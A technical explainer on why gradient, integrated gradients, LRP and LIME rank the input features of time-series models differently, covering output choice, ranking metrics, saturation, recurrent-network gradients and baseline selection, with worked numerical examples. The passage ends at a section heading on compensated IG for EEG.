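# Gradient, integrated gradients, LRP and LIME on a time-series model, and why their feature rankings disagree

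## What an attribution ranks, and how two rankings are compared

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model by scoring each input value for its share in the output. Users mostly read the scores as a ranking of the values from most to least important. Many of these methods began with images, where the scores colour the pixels of a heat map. They can also be applied to time series, such as heartbeats, electricity consumption or machine sensor readings, because they need only a model and an array of input values.

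The gradient, the simplest of the four methods, scores each input value by how fast the model's output changes when that value changes slightly (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013). Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two inputs (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, 2017). Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output value back through the network and divides it among the inputs (Bach, Binder and colleagues, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, 2015). LIME masks parts of the input at random and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, *Why Should I Trust You?*, 2016).

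### The input window

Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023), in *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, trained a convolutional network on data from a NASA simulator to predict how many operating cycles an aircraft engine has left before it fails. Each input is a window of 160 time steps from 20 channels, including altitude, fuel flow, fan speed and about a dozen temperatures and pressures. The output is one number, the remaining life.

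A window $x$ has $T$ time steps and $D$ channels, and each point $x_{t,d}$ is the value of channel $d$ at time step $t$. The model turns the window into a number $f(x)$. An attribution is a $T \times D$ matrix with one score $a_{t,d}$ for each point. For the engine, each window gets its own set of 3,200 scores.

Altitude in feet runs to tens of thousands while a Mach number stays near one, so a gradient per foot and a gradient per unit of Mach are not comparable. Solís-Martín and colleagues subtracted each channel's mean and divided by its standard deviation. A gradient then measures the change in predicted life per standard deviation of the channel, and an input of zero means the channel's average rather than a missing reading.

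### Choices that come before the method

An attribution explains one number, and many models return several. A forecaster that predicts the next 24 hours returns 24, each with its own attribution, and the inputs that matter for the first hour need not matter for the last. A classifier poses a subtler choice. Its last layer produces a raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities $y_c$ that add up to one. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, wrote out how the two gradients relate:

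$$\text{gradient of } y_c = y_c \Big( g_c - \sum_i y_i\, g_i \Big)$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the raw score $z_i$ and the sum runs over all classes, $c$ included. The gradient of the probability therefore mixes in the scores of all the other classes.

Suppose a heartbeat classifier with two classes, normal and abnormal, gives "abnormal" a probability of $y = 0.9$ for one heartbeat. Raising input P increases both class scores at a rate of 3, while raising input Q increases the abnormal score at a rate of 1 and decreases the normal score at the same rate. By the gradient of the abnormal score, P (3) outranks Q (1). With two classes, the gradient of the abnormal probability is $y(1-y)$ times the difference between the two score gradients. This gives 0 for P and $0.09 \times 2 = 0.18$ for Q, so Q now outranks P, although the model, the heartbeat and the method are the same.

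The papers that introduced the four methods differ in which model output they explain. Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the raw class score. For a companion technique in the same paper, they explained that a class's probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall. LRP also usually starts from the raw score; *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applied LRP to recordings of people walking, removed the softmax first. Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for a function with values between 0 and 1, and Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a class probability. Running all four on a classifier with these original settings therefore compares explanations of two different quantities, the raw score and the probability.

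Whether it is better to attribute probabilities or raw scores remains an open question. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities for IG, partly because two networks can return identical probabilities from very different raw scores. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that IG and related methods did better on raw scores for image models, while results for gradients fluctuated. In 2025, *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* still described the choice as debated. When comparing methods, using the same quantity for all of them matters more than which quantity is used.

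A ranking can use signed scores or their absolute values. In LRP, as Bach and colleagues set it up, a positive score marks evidence for the class and a negative score marks evidence against it. The signs of LIME's weights have the same meaning. A gradient's sign instead gives the direction in which the output would move if the input value rose, whether or not the present value supports the prediction. Simonyan and colleagues dropped the sign and ranked by absolute value. Suppose three points in the engine window score +5, +1 and −6. The point scoring −6 comes last in a signed ranking but first in an absolute one. It shortens the predicted life the most, so a maintenance engineer would probably not want it ranked last. Rankings usually use absolute values, but these hide cases where two methods give the same point large scores with opposite signs.

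Finally, a ranking can order single points, whole time steps, whole channels, or segments, which are runs of neighbouring time steps. Ranking anything coarser than points requires a rule for combining their scores, and the choice of rule can change the order. If fuel flow scores +4 and core speed −4 at the same time step, the plain sum is 0, the largest absolute score is 4 and the sum of absolute scores is 8. A time step whose only nonzero score is +3 ranks above it by the plain sum but below it by the other two rules. For colour images, Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value across the colour channels.

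Solís-Martín and colleagues applied LIME to time series by masking segments instead of single points, because an input with thousands of points is too large to test point by point. LIME then returns one score per segment, while a gradient returns one per point, so the scores must be brought to the same level before their rankings can be compared. Copying each segment's score to all its points produces long runs of ties, so it is fairer to combine the gradient's scores within each segment. Coarser levels also suit the data because, as Schlegel and Keim (2021) note in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, time series form neighbourhoods along the time axis. Two methods that pick adjacent time steps may have found the same event even though their point rankings differ.

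The level may greatly change the measured agreement. On images, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found a rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and a related masking method when both scored patches of pixels, and 0.001 between IG and a smoothed version of the gradient when both scored single pixels. The two comparisons also used different pairs of methods, so we can't conclude that the level alone caused the gap.

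Averaging over many windows also requires choosing whether to combine raw scores or ranks. A few windows with very large scores can dominate a mean of raw scores. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) avoids this by ranking the regions within each image and then combining the ranks.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) turns such points into a short protocol to follow before reporting that two methods disagree. The first step is to check that both methods explain the same output at the same level of detail. The next is to compare their reference inputs and their ways of removing a feature, and the last is to measure the numerical error in each method. A difference counts as substantive disagreement only if it remains after these checks.

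### Measuring how alike two rankings are

The raw scores of different methods have no common scale. LIME returns the coefficients of a regression, while IG returns shares of a difference between two outputs. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 24 considered such values not directly comparable. Most comparisons therefore use only the order of the features.

Spearman's correlation, $\rho$, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation computed on the ranks. For $n$ inputs without ties it equals

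$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of input $i$. Kendall's tau, $\tau$, looks at pairs. It takes the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of all pairs. Both measures run from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones, with values near 0 for unrelated ones. Top-$k$ overlap ignores everything below rank $k$. Its Jaccard form divides the number of inputs that appear in both top-$k$ sets by the number that appear in at least one. Krishna and colleagues divide by $k$ instead, which gives a higher figure for any partial overlap, so results in the two forms should not be mixed.

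Suppose methods A and B score five of the engine's channels as follows (the numbers are invented).

| Channel | Score, A | Rank, A | Score, B | Rank, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel flow | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Core speed | 0.80 | 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Altitude | 0.03 | 3 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Mach number | 0.02 | 4 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Throttle angle | 0.01 | 5 | 0.03 | 3 |

Both methods rank fuel flow and core speed in the top two, so the top-2 Jaccard overlap is 1. The squared rank differences add up to 10, which gives $\rho = 1 - 60/120 = 0.5$. Of the ten pairs of channels, six have the same order in both rankings and four have opposite orders, so $\tau = 0.2$. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from the other three channels, to which both methods assign little importance.

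With more inputs, top-k overlap and $\rho$ can give nearly opposite results, because $\rho$ over thousands of points mostly reflects the order of the unimportant ones. If two rankings of the engine's 3,200 points agree except that the points ranked 1 to 10 in one are ranked 11 to 20 in the other, their top-10 sets do not overlap, yet $\rho$ exceeds 0.999999. If the rankings instead share their top two points and reverse all the rest, the top-2 overlap is 1 and $\rho$ is about −0.996.

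*Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2022) objects to rank correlation for a related reason. Tiny differences in score can flip ranks and lower Kendall's tau, so the paper recommends Pearson's correlation on the scores themselves. In the table above, Pearson's correlation is 0.99, which fits the impression that A and B largely agree. But a few large scores can determine nearly all of its value, and it does not show whether the methods agree about inputs of middling importance. Reporting several measures takes little extra work. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), for instance, gives Spearman, Pearson and cosine similarity for each channel when it compares two attribution methods on a neural time-series model.

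### Agreement, stability and faithfulness

A high correlation between two methods shows that their rankings are similar, but not that either is right, as Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) argue in *Order in the Court*. Methods can agree simply because they compute attributions in similar ways. On a recurrent network that classified film reviews, Neely and colleagues measured a Kendall's tau of 0.97 between IG and a method built on IG, and they left such pairs out of their averages for that reason.

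Disagreement also does not prove that one method is wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where the inputs are 1 and 3 and the reference is zero for both. IG assigns the entire output of 1 to the first input, because that input is always the smaller one along the straight path from the reference. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could switch from reference to actual value, assigns one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective, even though the function is fully known.

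Stability is whether a single method's ranking survives a repeat run, a small change to the input or a retraining of the model. Solís-Martín and colleagues measure two versions of it. The first, identity, requires that the same input always receive the same explanation, which a method that uses random sampling can fail to do. The second, which they call stability, requires that similar inputs receive similar explanations. Retraining can also change a ranking. In a test with 50 retrained tree-based models, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports a flip rate of 0.508 between a raw signal and its five-step average, so which of the two ranked higher was close to a coin toss. The two features had a correlation of 0.996. Stability doesn't make a ranking useful, since a method that always ranked the channels alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

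*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour on a particular input. This differs from plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. A ranking that puts exhaust temperature first may convince an engineer even though the network hardly responds to that variable.

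Faithfulness is harder to measure than to define, because reasonable tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for several criteria, including two common ones, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the selected inputs are kept, and comprehensiveness measures how much the output falls when they are deleted. Suppose a model has two redundant temperature sensors $a$ and $b$ and one pressure sensor $c$, and its output is $0.6\max(a,b) + 0.4c$. All three read 1, and deleting a sensor sets its reading to 0. Keeping only $a$ gives an output of 0.6 and keeping only $c$ gives 0.4, so $a$ scores higher on sufficiency. Deleting $a$ changes nothing, because $b$ still reads 1, while deleting $c$ lowers the output by 0.4, so $c$ scores higher on comprehensiveness. Such redundancy is common in sensor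 data. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) found a similar disagreement on synthetic series with known relevant features, where the results of tests that alter the input corresponded only weakly to the results of comparing attributions with those known features.

Even a perfectly faithful ranking describes the model, not real-world causes. If altitude ranks first for the engine network, the network's output depends heavily on altitude, but flying lower would not necessarily make the engine last longer. Sarpong and Commey list this kind of causal misreading among the errors they find in published applied work. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a medical data set in which the patient ID correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A faithful attribution for a model trained on those data would rank the ID near the top, which would be useful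 because it would expose a flaw in the data that accuracy figures don't show.

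## The gradient as a measure of local sensitivity

The gradient attribution of a point is the partial derivative of the chosen output with respect to that point:

$$a_{t,d} = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

A score of 2 means that raising the value at that point by 0.01, while all other points stay the same, raises the output by about 0.02. The absolute value of this score is called saliency. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) used the gradient of a class probability as an explanation. Simonyan and colleagues justified the score by analogy with linear models, where a large weight marks an important feature. Near any given input, a network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient.

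Estimating the gradient by nudging each of the engine window's 3,200 points separately would take 3,200 extra runs of the network. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, finds all the derivatives in one backward pass. The network first computes its output and stores the intermediate values. The algorithm then works back from the output to the inputs, multiplying by the derivative of each operation and adding the results where several paths meet.

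In the network $f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2)$, the ReLU passes positive values on unchanged and turns negative values into zero. If both inputs are 1, the ReLU receives 2 and its derivative is 1, so the gradients with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $2 \times 1 \times 3 = 6$ and $2 \times 1 \times (-1) = -2$. If $x_1$ falls to 0 while $x_2$ stays at 1, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs zero, and both gradients are 0.

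### Sensitivity and contribution

In a linear model, the gradient with respect to an input is that input's weight, whatever the input's value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts total capital from two investments as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. If someone puts \$100,000 into the first investment and \$1,000 into the second, the first contributes \$105,000 to the total and the second \$10,000, but the gradient ranks the second higher because its weight is 10 rather than 1.05. This ranking correctly shows where the next dollar would add the most, but not where most of the capital came from.

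Some papers therefore do not count the gradient as an attribution. *Gradient-based Explanations for Deep Learning Survival Models* (2025) calls it an output-sensitivity method. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for language models, because whether the input at a time step mattered for the prediction depends on its actual value as well as on the model's sensitivity to it.

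*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) compares gradients with the known effects of variables in simulated tabular data. For continuous variables, the correlation between gradients and true effects varied widely around zero. In another simulation, only 10 of 20 variables influenced the outcome, and the gradient identified those 10 almost perfectly when their effects were linear. The networks were small and the variables uncorrelated, so sensor data would probably be harder. Still, a gradient ranking seems better suited to finding which channels a model uses than which readings produced one prediction.

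### Saturation, noise and units

The gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. A decisive input can have a gradient of zero if the output has levelled off, or saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the input accounts for the entire output, but its gradient is 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a network with two inputs whose output stops growing once their sum exceeds 1. If both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and setting only one input to zero doesn't change the output. Two redundant sensors can produce the same situation.

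Saturation is common in trained networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, gradually brightened 30 images from black to normal and recorded an image classifier's output. For most images, the output had levelled off by about 20% of normal brightness. In a photo of a camera, the highest gradients lay mostly beside and above the camera, but blacking out those areas only changed the class probability from 0.994 to 0.997. The paper also tested a recurrent language model that predicted "than" after "the shareholders claimed more". "More" ranked third of the four words by absolute gradient, but first by a wide margin by integrated gradients. Nobody knows the correct ranking for this sentence, but "than" often follows "more". The paper's hypothesis is that gradients saturate after a network has learned a feature well. If so, high accuracy would not prevent saturation.

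The gradient can also be noisy, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and its slope can jump from one piece to the next. Suppose the output rises with one input at an average slope of 0.1, but in a fine zigzag with slopes that alternate between 5.1 and −4.9. The zigzag may move the output by only a few thousandths, yet the gradient's magnitude is about 5 everywhere. This input would rank above one with a steady slope of 1, although the second input has ten times the effect over any sizeable change.

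Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found such jumps in an image classifier. When they changed an image too slightly for people to notice, the predicted class stayed the same, but the gradient with respect to a single pixel fluctuated strongly. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, proved that in plain ReLU networks the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, falling to about 0.001 after ten layers. Skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, slow this decline. The proof covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training.

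Schlegel and Keim point out that heat maps for time series can show high scores right next to irrelevant time points, although one would expect a model to learn patterns over time rather than single moments. This scatter could be a flaw of the gradient, or it could accurately reflect an erratic model. Smilkov and colleagues could not tell which in 2017, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes the cause as uncertain.

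The gradient depends on each channel's units. Converting altitude from feet to kilometres makes its gradient 3,281 times larger, even if engineers adjust the network's first layer so that every prediction stays the same. Standardising the channels, as Solís-Martín and colleagues did, removes the dependence on units but makes the ranking depend on the data used for scaling. If altitude has a standard deviation of 10,000 feet over whole flights but 1,000 feet at cruise, scaling by the cruise data makes its gradient ten times smaller than scaling by the whole-flight data does.

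### Early time steps in a recurrent network

A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time and carries a hidden state $h_t$ forward. An input at step $t$ can reach an output at the final step $T$ only through all the states in between, so its gradient contains one factor for each step:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

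If these factors are mostly smaller than 1, the product shrinks towards zero for early steps. This is the vanishing gradient problem, best known as an obstacle to training.

The simplest case is $h(t) = 0.9\,h(t-1) + x(t)$, starting from zero and running for 50 steps, with $h(50)$ as the output. The last step has a gradient of 1 and the first has $0.9^{49}$, or about 0.006. The last ten steps account for 65% of the total gradient. The gradient is accurate here. The model has almost no memory of the first step, so raising $x(1)$ by 1 raises the output by only 0.006. But the first step can still contribute the most to the output. If $x(1)$ is 1,000 and all other values are 1, the first step adds 5.7 and the last adds 1.

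A model that keeps the first reading to the end might have the output $\tanh(10\,x(1)) + 0.01\,x(50)$. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1. If both readings are 1, the gradient is about 0.00000008 for the first step and 0.01 for the last. But changing the first reading to −1 moves the output by 2, while doing the same to the last reading moves it by 0.02. The gradient alone therefore cannot show whether a model ignores early steps or has saturated on them. A large change to the early readings can, because it moves the output only if the model has saturated.

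Both situations can arise in an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell and gates whose values lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the memory is kept at each step. If its value stays at 0.9, the gradient shrinks over 49 steps as in the first example. If it stays at 0.99, 61% of the gradient remains. The gates can also saturate. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) note in *Not Just A Black Box* that the gates' gradients are close to zero at high and low inputs, even when those inputs are very significant.

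In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) tested saliency maps on LSTMs. They generated random series of 100 steps and 100 channels and planted a signal in the early, middle or late steps. The network had to use this signal to tell two classes apart. They then scored the overlap between the saliency map and the absolute input values from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). One LSTM variant used max pooling, which takes each hidden unit's largest value over all time steps instead of relying on the final state.

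| Steps with the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | With max pooling: accuracy | With max pooling: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 99.9% | 0.002 |
| 30–70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100.0% | 0.001 |
| 70–100 | 100.0% | 0.019 | 100.0% | 0.002 |

The ordinary LSTM did little better than guessing on the early signal. It had not learned the signal, so the signal's absence from the saliency map is not a failure of the gradient. The gradient failed more clearly on the middle signal, where the LSTM classified 98.6% of the series correctly but its saliency map highlighted only the last few steps. The overlap figures should be read with some caution, because the measure compares sizes as well as positions. A map with the right order but very small values would also score near zero.

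Ismail and colleagues also used brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. Models trained only on the rest period did no better than chance, so that period held no useful information about the task, yet it contained more than 70% of the LSTM's top-ranked points. Removing the LSTM's top 10% of points lowered its accuracy by 2%, while removing the points that ranked highest in a second network lowered it by 6%. The LSTM had therefore relied on information that its own gradients did not identify.

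The second network was an LSTM that has access to all earlier inputs at every step, which Ismail and colleagues propose as a remedy. This gives the gradient a short path to early inputs, and on the planted signals it raised the overlap to between 0.10 and 0.12. However, it is a different model, so its saliency map does not explain an LSTM already in use. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues later found in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) that the type of network affected the quality of the maps more than the attribution method did.

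### Gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Two simple repairs keep the trained model as it is. Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of its input:

$$a_{t,d} = x_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient times input as an estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. For a linear model the estimate is exact. Gradient times input gives the two investments scores of 105,000 and 10,000, which reverses the gradient's order, and it moves the reading of 1,000 in the fading recurrent model from last place to first. For curved functions the estimate can be far off. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the score is 18, but setting the input to zero changes the output by only 9. Ancona and colleagues show that in ReLU networks, gradient times input gives the same scores as a basic LRP rule.

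Multiplying the gradient by the input removes the dependence on scale, since a change from feet to kilometres divides the value by the same factor that multiplies the gradient. But the ranking then depends on where each channel has its zero. A temperature of 20 °C is 293 kelvin, so switching to kelvin leaves the gradient unchanged but makes the score almost 15 times larger. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by shifting all pixel values in images of digits by a constant and adjusting the network to compensate. The predictions and gradients stayed identical, while the maps of gradient times input changed.

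Multiplying the gradient by the input always gives an input of zero a score of zero, so Smilkov and colleagues warn that this method can never highlight a black ball if black is coded as 0. In standardised sensor data, the same happens to any reading that equals its channel's average, even if the model treats a normal temperature as strong evidence that the engine is healthy. The multiplication also doesn't fix saturation, because a gradient of zero times any input is still zero.

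SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced, deals with noise instead. It adds random noise to the input $n$ times and averages the resulting gradients:

$$a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

$\nabla f$ is the matrix of gradients and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a $\sigma$ of 10–20% of the input's range and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. They judged the results by eye on images, so these settings are only a starting point for time series.

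SmoothGrad lowers the scores of inputs whose gradients keep changing sign and preserves the scores of those with a steady slope. The zigzag input from above drops from about 5 to 0.1 and now ranks below the input with a steady slope of 1. This only works if the average keeps the signs. Some versions average absolute values, which would leave the zigzag input at 5 and in first place. Sarpong and Commey add that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, while the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

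SmoothGrad leaves the fading recurrent model's ranking unchanged because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. It helps with saturation only if the noise moves the input into a region where the gradient is nonzero. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 almost never does this, so the score stays at zero. A standard deviation of 1 gives a score of about 0.16, but noise that strong may make a sensor window unlike any real recording. Integrated gradients needs no noise here because its path from a reference input of zero passes through the region with a nonzero gradient.

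## Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

Integrated gradients (IG) compares the input $x$ with a reference input $x'$, called the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of a point as

$$a_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the whole window moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the point's average gradient along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the point itself moves. Economists had already used the same formula to divide the cost of a joint project among its participants.

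For the saturated function $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, with a baseline of zero, the gradient is 1 between 0 and 1 and 0 between 1 and 2. IG multiplies the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance from the baseline, 2, to get a score of 1, which is the entire output. For $f(x) = x^2$ at $x = 3$, with the same baseline, IG gives 9, which is the change in the output, whereas gradient times input gave 18.

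### Taking enough steps

In practice, a sum over $m$ steps replaces the integral:

$$a_{t,d} \approx (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d})\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

Each step needs one gradient calculation. With one step and a baseline of zero, the formula reduces to gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for an LSTM that translates sentences, because that network is highly nonlinear.

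The exact IG scores of all points add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and comparing the sum of the computed scores with this difference shows whether the number of steps is large enough. By the chain rule, the gradients times the distances add up to the rate at which the output changes at each position on the line, and the integral of that rate is the total change.

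For the recurrent model above, with output $\tanh(10\,x(1)) + 0.01\,x(50)$, the check requires the scores to add up to 1.01 when both readings are 1 and the baseline is zero. With 20 steps they add up to only 0.76, because the steps are too coarse for the steep rise in the output near the baseline. With 100 steps they reach 0.96. Taking each gradient at the middle of its interval instead of the end gives 1.01 with 20 steps. In every case, IG ranks the first reading far above the last, whereas the plain gradient ranked it below the last.

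The check only covers the total. Errors of +0.2 at one point and −0.2 at another would cancel and pass unnoticed, so it also helps to double $m$ and see whether the top of the ranking changes. Passing the check doesn't mean that the baseline is suitable, since completeness holds for any baseline.

### What the axioms guarantee

Sundararajan and colleagues justified IG mainly by argument rather than experiment, because every test they could think of failed to separate flaws in the attribution method from flaws in the model or effects of altering the data. They therefore listed properties, called axioms, that any attribution method should have.

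The first is sensitivity, which requires a nonzero score for a point if the input and baseline differ only there and their outputs differ. The plain gradient violates this in the saturated example. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any point the model does not depend on. Implementation invariance requires identical attributions for two networks that return the same output for every input. Without this axiom, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains, the scores may carry information about the architecture. IG satisfies all three axioms.

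These guarantees barely constrain a ranking. Sensitivity applies only when the input and baseline differ at a single point, which hardly ever happens in a sensor window because nearly every point differs from its baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that when this condition isn't met, completeness only ensures that at least one score is nonzero. Implementation invariance is similarly limited. Two networks may give the same predictions for every recorded flight but differ on the artificial windows between the baseline and the input, and IG may then rank their inputs differently.

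The axioms so far allow more than one ranking for the same model. For $f = x_1 x_2$, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the straight-line path gives each input a score of 0.5. A path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1, and the opposite order reverses the ranking. All three paths satisfy completeness, sensitivity and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. This is a good reason to prefer it, although two sensors rarely play exactly interchangeable roles in a trained network.

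### What zero means in a sensor window

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists another property that matters for sensor data. Shifting or rescaling the input and baseline together, and adjusting the model to match, leaves the IG scores unchanged. A reading of 20 °C with a baseline of 15 °C gets the same score as 293 K with a baseline of 288 K. But many programs default to a baseline of zero, and the score then depends on where zero falls on the scale, as it does with gradient times input.

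In raw data, a baseline of zero may mean an aircraft on the ground, a stopped fan or a dead sensor. In standardised (z-scored) data, it is the channel's average. For example, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (Šarčević and Frid, 2026) standardised 19 channels of brain recordings (EEG) using only the training data, so a zero baseline is the average of the training recordings.

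A baseline that uses the series average at every time step is a flat line, which may be realistic for an engine at cruise but not for a heartbeat. In *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms*, Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie (2026) object to an all-zero baseline because no condition of the heart produces one. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes a similar point about models of the atmosphere and other changing systems, because the average state of such a system may never occur.

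IG gives no credit to a reading that equals its baseline, just as gradient times input gives none to an input of zero. Suppose a model rates an engine's health from one standardised temperature $z$ as $\max(0, 1-|z|)$. The rating peaks at 1 when the temperature is average. With a baseline of zero, an average reading gets no credit, even though the rating depends only on temperature. If the baseline is instead an overheated engine at $z = 2$, the same reading gets a credit of 1.

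This effect can be mistaken for a finding about the model. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* applied IG to Lorenz-63, a chaotic system with three variables, and used its mean state as the baseline. All three variables showed little importance near the centre of the region through which the system moves. States there are close to the mean, so IG tends to give them low scores whatever the model does.

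### Comparing baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero, so that the scores add up to roughly the output itself. A model that predicts remaining engine life has no such neutral input, so its scores explain the difference between its prediction for the window and its prediction for the chosen baseline. If the network predicts 40 cycles for the window and 90 for the baseline, the scores add up to −50.

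| Baseline | What the scores explain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero in raw units | Difference from a window of zero readings | Such a window may only occur when sensors fail |
| Channel mean | Difference from a flat, average window | Average readings get no credit |
| One training window | Difference from one real recording | Another recording may give another ranking |
| Many training windows, with the scores averaged | Difference from the average prediction for those windows | Scores vary somewhat with the sample |

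The last option, expected gradients, computes IG for many baselines and averages the scores. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows that the averaged scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the mean output of the baselines, so the completeness check still works. Expected gradients need not take much more compute than ordinary IG, because each step can use a new baseline.

Averaging the scores from several baseline windows can give a different result from averaging the windows first. For the health rating above, baselines at $z = -2$ and $z = 2$ each give an average reading a score of 1, so the averaged score is also 1. Averaging the baselines first gives a single baseline of zero, and the score falls to 0.

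According to *FRInGe* (2026), averaging over baselines makes attributions more stable and less dependent on any one baseline, but the analyst still has to choose which windows to average. Averaging over healthy engines explains why this engine differs from a healthy one, while averaging over all engines explains why it differs from the fleet. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) took the first approach in particle physics, where a baseline averaged from background events gave consistently more reasonable attributions than a baseline of zeros. This result is encouraging, but attributions that look reasonable may not be faithful to the model.

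A real recording used as the baseline needs to be aligned in time with the input. To explain a network that recognises physical activity from an electrocardiogram (ECG), Getnet and colleagues used a resting person's ECG as the baseline. If the two recordings start at different phases of the heartbeat, IG subtracts a peak from a flat stretch, and the resulting scores have nothing to do with exertion. They therefore tried every shift of the resting ECG within one heartbeat and kept the one that had the largest absolute inner product with the target ECG. The highest scores then fell on the P and T waves, two of the smaller bumps in each heartbeat. One shift probably cannot align a long recording completely, because a runner's heart beats faster than a resting one.

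### Compensated IG for EEG

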